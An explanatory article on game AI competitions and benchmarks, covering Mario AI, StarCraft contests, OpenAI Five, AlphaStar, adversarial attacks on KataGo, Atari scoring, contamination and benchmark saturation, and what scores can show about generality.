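# Game AI Competitions, Benchmark Saturation and Claims of Generality

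## Games as tests of AI, and what a score can show

In game AI competitions and benchmarks, computer programs play games, and researchers use the scores to compare artificial intelligence (AI) methods. The practice is about as old as computing. Alan Turing worked out chess moves with pen and paper, following a procedure for machines that did not exist yet. Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned by playing against itself, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (Togelius, 2016) tells this history and argues that video games should replace board games as tests of AI. Over the past two decades they largely have, first in contests on single titles such as StarCraft, then in collections of many games, and lately in games that designers write to be new to every system.

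A score records how many points a particular program got when run in a particular way. People often conclude much more from it. A claim of generality is a claim that a score shows ability beyond the tasks in the test. Whether that claim holds depends on details of the test that the score leaves out.

### The parts of a test

The Mario AI Championship is a convenient example because the game is simple and widely known. Togelius, Shaker and colleagues built it on Infinite Mario Bros, an open-source clone of Nintendo's Super Mario Bros, and describe it in *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012* (2013). The player guides Mario through a two-dimensional world with gaps and enemies. The game program is the environment, and the agent is the system that observes the game and chooses actions in it. Every 40 milliseconds of game time, the agent receives a 22 by 22 array describing the area around Mario,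 plus a few extra variables, and chooses one of 16 actions. Its score is proportional to how far it gets towards the goal on 40 levels.

A level is one layout of a game; the rules stay the same from level to level. Infinite Mario Bros uses procedural generation, in which an algorithm lays out the levels, so new ones never run out.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and anyone can run it at any time. A competition is an event in which organisers publish the software and rules, entrants build agents and submit them by a deadline, and the organisers run all the entries under the same conditions and rank them. The format is still in use; the IEEE Conference on Games' *Competitions at IEEE CoG 2026* (2026) gave entrants until 10 August 2026 to submit agents for a deck-building card game, with results to follow at the conference.

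Organisers often hold out some levels or games, so that entrants and their systems don't see them until the final test. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a small contest with three public games for development and three private ones that determined the ranking. Entrants were ranked by the number of levels they completed, and ties were broken by the number of actions they took.

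A competition ranks only its entrants, so first place can be weak evidence that a method is the best one known. The Mario contest drew 15 entries in 2009 and nine in 2010. In the next two years it drew fewer than the five that the organisers required for an official result, although researchers kept publishing papers that used the software. The game AI group at Queen Mary University of London (QMUL, 2022) counted a record 18 competitions at that year's IEEE conference, three of which had no entries.

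### Learning, looking ahead, and the harness

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The agent starts with a largely arbitrary policy, which is a rule for turning observations into actions. It plays, and the training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent then plays again, sometimes millions of times. Games suit this method because the score can serve as the reward. The Mario organisers added a separate Learning track for agents that improve with practice, by this or other methods. Each agent played a single level 10,000 times, and only its 10,001st attempt counted.

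An agent can play without practice if it plans with a forward model, a simulator that lets it try out moves before playing one. The agent simulates many sequences of actions from its current position, compares where they lead, plays the first action of the best one and starts again. With 16 possible actions per step, ten steps of Mario (less than half a second) allow about a trillion sequences, so a planner must choose which to simulate. The A* search algorithm always extends the sequence with the lowest estimated total cost, which is the cost so far plus an estimate of the cost still to come. Monte Carlo tree search instead plays out long runs of random moves and keeps statistics on which opening moves turned out well. Robin Baumgarten of Imperial College London won the 2009 Mario contest with A* and cleared every level, and no entry that relied on learning came close. It probably helped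 that the organisers had removed all chance from the game, because a simulated jump then ended exactly where the real one did.

Language models need additional software, called a harness, to play games. The harness gives the model observations, memory and tools, and carries out its actions. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested models on adaptations of popular phone and computer games, using a harness that paused the game after every second of play. At each pause, the harness sent the model recent screenshots and the model's own notes, and received five lists of actions for the next second. Changing the notes or the pauses could change the score even if the model stayed the same. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes such a test as evaluating "the harness and the model working together".

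### Four claims that a score may support

Suppose that an agent wins a Mario contest. Its developers could claim any of four things, each stronger than the one before:

1. Skill on the tested levels.
2. Skill on new levels of the same game.
3. Skill on new games of a known kind.
4. Skill on unfamiliar kinds of task.

Results from the Learning track could show only that an agent was skilled at the tested levels, because in a game without chance, an agent can find one good series of button presses for a level and replay it.

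Measuring an agent's skill on new levels requires testing it on held-out levels. An agent that has memorised where the gaps are will fail when they move. This is overfitting, which means fitting a system to the known tasks in ways that do not help on new ones. But some new levels differ more than others from the known ones. For 2010 the Mario organisers changed the level generator so that some levels contained dead ends, where Mario has to turn back and try another path. Although the rules of the game stayed the same, every agent that relied purely on search did worse because the number of possible paths exploded, and no entry cleared all the levels. The 2009 results had shown the strength of search only on levels from one generator, which are a small part of the levels that the game allows.

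A test of skill on new games of a known kind has to vary the rules too. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) suggested breaking Mario into components, such as the physics of jumping, the effect of touching an enemy and the conditions for winning, and recombining them into a family of related games. If an agent played well on games in the family that its developer had never seen, that would support a claim of such skill. The General Video Game AI competition later took a similar approach, testing agents on unseen arcade-style games.

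Claims of generality can be ambiguous, as *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains. Developers may reuse a learning algorithm and train a new policy for each game, or they may reuse one trained policy on all of them. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system, handled more than 150 tasks with a single training configuration, but it learned a separate policy for each. This is evidence that the training method is widely useful, but not that an agent trained on one game can play another.

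To show skill on unfamiliar kinds of task, the Mario agent would also have to handle a card game, a program whose goal nobody has explained, or work that isn't a game. A Mario score is not direct evidence of this skill. The evidence has to come from tasks that neither the developers nor the training data prepared the system for, which is hard to guarantee with language models.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test tasks or close variants of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a case from the earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks, which consist of puzzles on coloured grids. The Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think the grids as plain arrays of numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the code. Its training data very likely included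 a lot of ARC material.

Keeping test tasks private only partly protects a benchmark. If the private tasks closely resemble the public ones, developers can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles and then train it on the solutions. The model will not have seen the held-out puzzles, but it will have practised on others like them. The Foundation believes that something like this happened to its first two benchmarks, intentionally or not.

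Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that top scores are so close to the ceiling, or to one another, that the benchmark no longer separates systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, reserve the word for cases where the leaders are statistically indistinguishable and also near the highest score that seems attainable. They call it stagnation when the leaders are level but far from that ceiling, and a better method may end it. They add that saturation is sometimes good news, because systems that saturate a valid test have solved its task. That task may be narrow, though. In the Mario contest, Baumgarten's agent had solved the 2009 levels, and the organisers needed to add only one feature to the level generator to make the contest hard again.

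### The case for games

The broadest of the four claims has a formal counterpart. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment whose description is one bit longer therefore counts half as much. Nobody can compute this quantity, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. The definition also ignores how long the agent takes to compute its actions. Schaul and colleagues proposed approximating the quantity by drawing games at random from a game description language, favouring short descriptions, imposing a time limit and averaging the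 scores.

Togelius came to games from robotics, where his robots would have needed thousands of attempts at each task, at a few minutes per attempt, and usually broke down first. Many video games run far faster than real time on an ordinary computer and cost almost nothing. Their scores measure success, often finely enough to distinguish a poor player from a slightly better one. Games also vary widely in the skills they test. Super Mario Bros alone requires quick reactions, path planning and predictions about moving enemies, while StarCraft adds hidden information and Civilization adds very long plans.

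Finally, Togelius argues that people designed these games for human minds. Much of the fun of a game comes from learning it, so a game that holds people's interest probably exercises their abilities well. Ying and colleagues take this argument furthest, regarding games as miniatures of real activities and proposing to measure general intelligence by how well a machine learns all the games that people could invent for one another.

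The inference from playing a game well to thinking well in general is the weakest part of the case for games as tests of AI, because a game can exercise memory and judgement in a person without requiring either from a machine. Chess is the standard example. Researchers once expected that serious progress on chess would produce techniques for real-world problems, but in the opinion of Schaul and colleagues it did not. They also note that people tend to stop counting a problem as a test of intelligence once a computer has solved it. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that a machine that plays chess well can think well in general.

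Another difficulty is that entrants may design their programs around a particular game. In *Game-based AI competitions* (2014), Togelius argued that a researcher probably plays the game for a while, imagines how a program could play it, and then builds that program, rather than building an AI first and testing it on the game. Such a program may play very well and be good for nothing else. In *Which games are useful for testing artificial general intelligence?* (2016), his main requirement for a test of general ability was that it include more than one game, preferably games the developer doesn't know about.

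### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks, made a more basic objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A system's performance on a task depends heavily on the knowledge its developers built in and the practice it has had. With unlimited amounts of either, developers can produce as much skill as they like, and the score will not show how the system would handle something new. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill, taking into account its prior knowledge and experience.

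Three agents could clear the same 40 Mario levels and get identical scores, even if one had the physics of jumping coded by hand, another had practised each level 10,000 times, and the third had never encountered a platform game before. Only the third agent's score would be good evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar task.

Someone who just wants a program that plays Mario well has no reason to care where its skill came from. The objection matters when people infer one of the stronger claims from skill on the tested levels, because skill that developers built in or trained for may not extend beyond the situations they covered.

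However, efficiency is hard to measure. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions an agent takes in a new game and compares them with human play, but it doesn't count the model's internal reasoning. A model trained on millions of similar games could look efficient by this count, which is the problem Chollet raised. Human players also bring prior experience. The participants Ying and colleagues recruited had two minutes with each game, but they were 39 years old on average and had decades of experience with falling objects and, presumably, with screens.

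### Chronology

For the systems and benchmarks of 2015 to 2020, the years are the publication dates that Luo and colleagues cite.

- **2005:** The International General Game Playing Competition begins. Its entrants receive only a description of each game's rules, as Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, recount.
- **2009:** The first Mario AI competition takes place in August.
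- **2010:** The annual StarCraft AI Competition starts, counting back from the fifth edition, which Buro and Churchill (2014), in *AIIDE 2014 StarCraft Competition*, announced.
- **2012:** Marc Bellemare and Michael Bowling develop the first version of the Arcade Learning Environment, a framework for testing agents on Atari games.
- **2014:** Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues, in *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition*, report the first contest in that series.
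- **2015:** Google DeepMind publishes its Atari-playing networks in *Nature*.
- **2016:** DeepMind publishes AlphaGo, its Go program.
- **2019:** Papers appear on AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2. Chollet introduces ARC-AGI-1.
- **2020:** OpenAI researchers publish Procgen, a set of 16 game-like environments with generated levels.
- **March 2025:** ARC-AGI-2 appears.
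- **February 2026:** Ying and colleagues introduce AI GameStore.
- **March 2026:** The ARC Prize Foundation launches ARC-AGI-3.

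## Competitions on a single game: specialised entries and champions with blind spots

When a contest uses the same game every year, entrants have time to study it. They know the rules, often know the maps and the opponents, and can see what won last time. A trick that saves half a second or wins a few more matches moves an entry up the ranking even if it is useless outside the game, and it is often quicker to write than a general method that does the same job.

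In the Simulated Car Racing Competition, entrants wrote programs to drive a car in the racing game TORCS. Togelius recounts that evolutionary algorithms dominated the first years. These algorithms produce many variants of a neural network, keep the ones that drive best and vary those again, until the network can hold the car on the track. In later years, most of the best entries did this with simple hand-written code and used learning only to pick up the shape of the track, so that the program could adapt its driving.

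Lap times improved during the contest, which ran for more than five years. Perez-Liebana reports in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on general video game playing, that the entrants' algorithms also became harder to transfer to other problems. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) judged in *General Video Game AI* that the entries contained more game-specific engineering and arguably less general AI. These researchers ran a rival competition on unseen games, and they give no measurement of how general the racing entries were. Their account is still convincing, because an entrant who wants to win a race has no reason to train a network for a job that hand-written code does better.

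When path search succeeded in the Mario contest, the organisers responded by adding dead ends, which pure search handled badly. Such a change only counters a specialisation the organisers have noticed, and entrants can then fit their programs to the new levels.

### What the StarCraft contests rewarded

The StarCraft competition at the AIIDE conference has a longer record. It began in 2010, and AIIDE's *Call for StarCraft AI Competition* invites entries for 2026. In StarCraft, each player gathers resources, builds a base and raises an army from one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. David Churchill, who has organised the competition since 2011, also entered his own program, UAlbertaBot. His *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* (2016) describes the effects of each rule change.

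Overmind won the 2010 competition, a knock-out tournament of about 60 games. For 2011 the organisers required entrants to publish their source code, and had every program play every other one 30 times. Overmind did not enter again. Its developers didn't want to publish the code, and had found that it lost easily to early attacks from any of the three races, a weakness the short knock-out had not exposed. In the longer tournament, the top three formed a cycle. Skynet, the winner, beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat Aiur in 29 of 30, and Aiur beat Skynet in 19 of 30. When results form a cycle like this, an entry's rank depends partly on which other programs enter.

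From 2012, programs could save files between rounds and so learn about particular opponents. UAlbertaBot had three opening strategies and chose among them with the UCB1 formula. In its standard form, this picks the strategy i with the highest value of

wᵢ/nᵢ + √(2 ln N / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of times the program has used the strategy against this opponent, wᵢ is the number of those games it won, and N is the total number of games against that opponent. The first term favours strategies that have worked, and the second favours those the program has rarely tried. UAlbertaBot's win rate rose from 60% to 68.6% during the tournament, but the program slipped from second place to third. Two of the openings were badly implemented, and Churchill reckons the program would have finished second if it had used the good one every time.

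For 2013 he removed the two weak openings but kept one for use against Skynet, which had handled it badly, and UAlbertaBot won. By 2014 several rivals had strategies designed to beat it, and the same program finished seventh. In 2015 he tailored more openings to individual opponents, such as anti-aircraft units against Ximp, which always built flying carriers. UAlbertaBot then won most of its games against each of the other entries but came fourth overall, because it lost about a third of its games against some of the weakest ones.

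Learning between games could also decide who won. Čertický, Churchill and colleagues plot the 2017 contest round by round in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*. Iron, which did not learn during the contest, led for most of the 110 rounds and would have won if play had stopped after 80. ZZZKBot and PurpleWave, which adjusted their strategies to each opponent, overtook it near round 85.

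Some rules had little effect. A second contest, at the CIG conference, kept its maps secret up to 2015 to encourage general play. Its organisers began announcing the maps after finding that entrants rarely exploited knowledge of them. Entrants seem to have fitted their programs to their opponents much more than to the maps.

*Macro action selection with deep reinforcement learning in StarCraft* (2018) measured how much fitting a program to known opponents mattered. Its program, LastOrder, was trained against the 28 entrants in the 2017 contest and won 83% of 8,000 games against them, though the opponents could not learn between games. In the 2018 contest it came 11th of 25. The training set had included only four Terran programs, and LastOrder did badly against two new Terran entries. Excluding these and a few other difficult opponents, it won about 75% of its games against newcomers, so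 a good deal of its skill carried over.

### Methods that outlasted their game

The StarCraft competitions also give some support to the opposite view, that repeated work on one game produces methods others can use. UAlbertaBot had a search procedure that planned the fastest order for constructing buildings and units, and a combat simulator that predicted who would win a battle, so the program could retreat from battles it would lose. More than ten other entries built on its code. Churchill's group extended it to StarCraft II, and *TStarBots* (2018) credits its modular design as the inspiration for another StarCraft II agent.

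Justesen and Risi (2017), in *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning*, trained a neural network on recorded games to choose what to produce next, and used it in UAlbertaBot in place of the hand-written choices. The resulting bot beat the game's built-in Terran opponent and was competitive with UAlbertaBot's fixed rush, but the best hand-crafted strategies remained stronger.

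All of this reuse stayed within StarCraft. Perez-Liebana points to chess and Go for methods that spread to other games. Chess programmers developed transposition tables, which store a position's value so that the program doesn't have to analyse it again when a different order of moves leads to it. They also used iterative deepening, which searches one move ahead, then two, then three, until time runs out. Monte Carlo tree search came from Go. It later did very well in the competition on unseen games, and the StarCraft program LetaBot used it to move groups of units.

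Work on a single game can produce general methods, but that doesn't make the winning program general. Perez-Liebana expects that a strong entry in one of these contests would do no better than chance in most of the others, even if the contests shared an interface. He reports no test of this, but it fits how entrants built their programs. For example, all 15 StarCraft programs that Čertický and colleagues describe were at least partly rule-based.

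### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

At an event after the 2017 CIG contest, the professional StarCraft player Byung-Gu Song beat all three programs he faced, while a mid-level player lost to all three. Much better-funded laboratories soon produced stronger systems. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviewed those systems' matches and the conditions under which they were played.

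OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling one hero from a large roster. In 2018 the system beat a team of semi-professionals in the 99th percentile of skill, under simplified rules. The players could choose from only a few heroes and could not fight Roshan, a monster that teams normally take large risks to kill. Each player also had an invulnerable courier for carrying items, whereas the normal game gave each team one courier that could be killed. After complaints from players, OpenAI dropped most of the restrictions but kept the small pool of heroes. The system lost to professionals later that year, then beat OG, the world champions, in April 2019.

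OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 99.4% of the competitive games, but one team beat it ten times in a row. If every game had carried the same 0.6% chance of a loss, the chance of it losing ten given games in a row would have been about 6 in 10²³, so that team had almost certainly found a way of playing that it could not handle. The AI researcher Mike Cook had warned in 2018 that the system might fail in situations that had never come up when it practised against itself.

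Early in 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two StarCraft II professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private matches. That version could observe the whole map at once, apart from areas hidden from its units. For a live match the developers made it move a camera around the map, as human players must, and MaNa won. A single match can't show whether the camera made the difference or whether MaNa had learned from his earlier losses. Later that year DeepMind tested a later version on the public online ladder and reported in *Nature* that it had reached Grandmaster level, the top league.

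### Why fair matches are hard to arrange

OpenAI Five received the health and attack values of every visible unit as numbers, while a person has to click on each unit to see its values. It gave orders by specifying an ability and a target, while a person has to press keys and move a mouse, which is imprecise. OpenAI imposed a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, comparable to a human's, but observers still saw the five heroes coordinate in ways that looked impossible for people.

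Canaan and colleagues list seven ways in which the two sides of a match can be unfairly matched: what they can observe, how they can act, practice, knowledge compiled by others, computing power, psychological pressure and common sense. Common sense usually favours people, who can guess that they should collect coins and avoid fire. Practice is especially hard to compare fairly, because a person cannot play as many games as a self-training program, and a program lacks the general experience a person gains while growing up. Comparisons with human reference scores for Atari games have the same problem.

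Removing one of a program's advantages often changes what the match tests. If the program has to read the screen as pixels, the match partly tests computer vision. People also admire a human champion for calculating further ahead or staying calm, but may call the same advantage unfair in a machine. Canaan and colleagues conclude that only an artificial human could compete on completely fair terms.

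How much this matters depends on the claim. If the goal is a system that coordinates many units quickly, AlphaStar succeeded by doing so better than people. But if most of its wins came from fast and precise control, they are weak evidence that it had better strategic judgement. Go avoids much of this problem because both players see the whole board and speed of hand hardly matters, so it is a good game for finding weaknesses in a program's choice of moves.

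### The attacks on KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and capture a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo is superhuman in ordinary play with only a few dozen visits.

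Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. They froze KataGo and had the adversary play it repeatedly, learning only from its own side of the games. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attack could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little, so it trained first against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

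The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. These wins arguably relied on a technicality, and a simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped the attack completely.

The researchers added that rule and trained again. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

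The adversary loses to amateurs, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, so it is not simply a better Go player. Without further training, it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

People can carry out the attack unaided. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack to beat several more top programs. Enthusiasts and professionals had trained with KataGo and used it to analyse games since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited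 the flaw before.

### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with such rings. This made the original attack almost useless, but Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further and got its win rate back to 47% at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences.

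One defence was a simulated arms race of nine rounds, in which Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo against the latest adversary and a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The other was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and some people suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise. The team therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New attacks beat all three defences.

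| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program | Ring, by a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
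| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks require more computing power. The newly trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the defended program had 4,096 visits. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train its target, and most of the attacks that worked were still variations on the ring. People find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, whereas the defended programs had learned to handle particular rings but not the general idea.

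The most likely explanation is a lack of examples. The transformer result is evidence that convolutional networks are not the only cause. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an online post arguing that no Go program is truly superhuman, Wu suggested that a simple local method of counting the empty points around a group is right more than 99.9% of the time. Training then puts little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated, correct method. In a later comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, he put more weight on the fact that rings rarely occur when the program plays itself, and that what it learns from ordinary fights doesn't transfer to them.

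Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got a more hopeful result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network, which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, cut the ring attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, they measured this on 24 existing games and did not train a new adversary against their network, so it may still be vulnerable to new attacks. KataGo's own defence had also looked good against the old attack.

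Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work, but in their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times the resources that defending did. More efficient ways of finding failures could help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one called MADRID, which searches directly for a varied set of game situations in which a given agent does badly, without training an opponent.

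### Average and worst case

A program's average win rate is

W = Σ pᵢ · wᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of its games against opponents of type i, and wᵢ is its win rate against them. If one type accounts for 1 game in 1,000, losing every one of those games lowers W by at most 0.1 percentage points. The worst case is the smallest wᵢ, however rare that type is. An opponent who knows about a weakness can choose to be of that type every time, and then the program's average against everyone else is irrelevant.

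A high average win rate can hide weak results against particular opponents or on particular maps, even when nobody is deliberately attacking the program. BananaBrain won the 2023 AIIDE StarCraft contest with 84.54% of its games, according to *AIIDE 2023*. It won 48% of its games against the runner-up, Stardust, and *AIIDE 2023 map tables by bot* shows that this figure ranged from 14% to 86% depending on the map. Some of that spread is chance, since they played about 29 games per map, but probably not most of it.

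Training by self-play can leave weaknesses in a program, even though it rewards finding ways to beat the program itself. An idealised form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training covers only a tiny part of a game with around 10¹⁷² positions, and mostly the part that the program's own style of play leads to. A successful adversary proves that a program is at least as exploitable as the adversary's results show, while a failed search for one proves much less, because a better search might succeed.

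A common reply is that every player has weaknesses. This is true, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge it, since perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. Professionals misjudge complicated fights too. The comparison with people is somewhat unequal, because nobody can practise against a fixed copy of a professional for millions of games. Perhaps an adversary trained that way would find strange weaknesses in people as well.

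Tseng and colleagues therefore ask for less than perfection. They want a program that doesn't make losing blunders a human would avoid, that takes a lot of compute to train an adversary against, and that can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer. KataGo fell well short of the first standard, because a novice can easily learn to defend against the ring. A person who lost to it would probably notice and play differently in the next game, whereas a frozen program can lose the same way indefinitely. Updating the program while it plays might remove that difference, but Tseng and colleagues leave this defence to future work.

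## How the Atari benchmark was scored, mastered and re-scored

Entrants can tailor a program to one game much more easily than to fifty. The Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, had more than 500 games, including shooters, puzzles and sports games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that connects an agent to several dozen of these games through a single interface. The software, known as ALE, became the best-known benchmark in reinforcement learning.

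A game cartridge typically holds 2 to 4 kilobytes, and the console has 128 bytes of memory. The agent receives the screen, which is 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, and chooses one of 18 actions: nine joystick positions, each with or without the button. Its reward is usually the change in the game's score. The software can run at 6,000 frames per second, 100 times normal speed. Bellemare and colleagues also liked that commercial designers had made the games, because test problems written by AI researchers tend to reflect what they are already working on.

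### Tune on five games, test on fifty

Bellemare and colleagues worried that researchers would overfit to the games they knew, so they proposed that developers make all their design choices on a few training games, then run the finished method once on the others. For their own experiments, they used five training games and drew 50 test games at random from 123 that met some practical conditions. One of their methods, which looked for recurring objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the training games but much worse on the test games.

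The agents still practised on each test game, starting from scratch and training for 5,000 episodes (plays of the game) before playing 500 more for their score. As with DreamerV3, a good result would therefore show that the learning method works on new games, not that an already trained agent can play them.

### DQN and the loss of the held-out games

In 2015, DeepMind published the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learned many of these games from the screen alone. For each screen s and action a, the network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. After each move, the training algorithm computes a target

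y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next screen, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm then shifts Q(s, a) towards y. Over many updates, information about a reward spreads back to the moves that led to it.

Training of this kind is unstable, and DQN relied on several tricks. It stored past moves and trained on random samples of them, because successive frames are very similar. A second copy of the network, updated less often, supplied the estimates in the target. DeepMind also reduced every reward to −1, 0 or +1, so that the same settings would suit games with very different scoring. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) observed a side effect of this last trick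 in DQN's successors. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row earn one reward of 300, which the agent receives as 1, so it learns to knock the pins down one by one.

DeepMind used the same network design and settings for every game, but it trained a separate network on each game and reported that network's score on the same game. Hundreds of papers followed, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) found that researchers applied the original division into training and test games inconsistently. Some chose their settings using all the games, and others chose different settings for each game.

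The held-out games had been the only test of a method on games its developers hadn't tuned it for. Without them, an Atari score mainly shows skill on the tested levels. It is still some evidence that the learning method is broadly useful, since a single group of settings is unlikely to work on more than 50 games by luck. Machado and colleagues recommended going back to the split, but the field kept measuring progress by how many of the same 57 games an agent had mastered.

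### The human-normalised score

A point in one game is not worth the same as a point in another, so researchers rescale the scores:

human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play gets 0 and the chosen human reference gets 100. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, *Nature* published an average of 401.2 points for DQN in 2015. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference scores for Breakout as 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human. The result is

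100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) ≈ 1,387

DQN scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, the same as random play, so its normalised score is 0 whatever human score is used as the reference. DQN is excellent at the other game and fails at this one, but the mean of the two results is about 694, which could be mistaken for the result of a player seven times as good as a person.

The highest possible normalised score is also much higher in some games than in others. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the human reference −4,337 and a perfect run −3,272, so no agent can have a normalised score above 108. In Beam Rider, a space shooter, DeepMind's MuZero reached a normalised score of 27,469, which adds 482 points to its mean over 57 games.

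The median, the middle score when games are ranked by score, avoids this problem but ignores the size of almost all the other scores. An agent could score zero on nearly half the games without affecting it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommended the interquartile mean instead, which pools the scores from all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest.

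The choice matters in practice. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares several agents, including its own, on 26 games after a short period of training:

| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | 93 | 34 | 42 |
| MR.Q | 91 | 40 | 41 |
| SPR | 65 | 42 | 43 |

NASDAQ has the highest mean and the lowest median, while SPR has the lowest mean and the highest median. SPR ranks first by interquartile mean and MR.Q last, but with five runs per game, one-point differences are barely meaningful. Much of NASDAQ's advantage in the mean comes from Boxing, where it scored 75 points to SPR's 38. The human reference score for Boxing is only 12.1, so that game alone accounts for about 12 of the 28 points between their means.

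### From DQN to Agent57

To compare their agents with DQN, researchers usually trained them for 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of continuous play. Rainbow, which combined six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200 and a mean of about 800. By 2019, two DeepMind agents scored above the human reference on most of the 57 games, MuZero on 51 and R2D2 on 52.

The agents often learned nothing in the remaining games. Some of these games need a lot of exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, an agent may have to take hundreds of correct actions before it receives any reward, and random button presses almost never get that far. Other games make it hard to tell which action caused a result. Skiing adds a five-second penalty for each missed gate, but the agent receives the penalties only at the end of the run.

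Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, dealt with both problems. Their agent gives itself a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it maximises

r = rₑ + β · rᵢ

where rₑ is the game's own reward, rᵢ is the bonus for novelty, and β sets how much novelty counts. The agent learns 32 policies at once, each with its own β and discount factor γ. The discount factor decides how far ahead a policy looks. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps 0.004% of its value if γ is 0.99, but 90% if γ is 0.9999, which is what Skiing requires. Before each episode, the agent picks a policy with a variant of the formula UAlbertaBot used to choose its openings in StarCraft, favouring policies that have recently scored well or that it has rarely tried.

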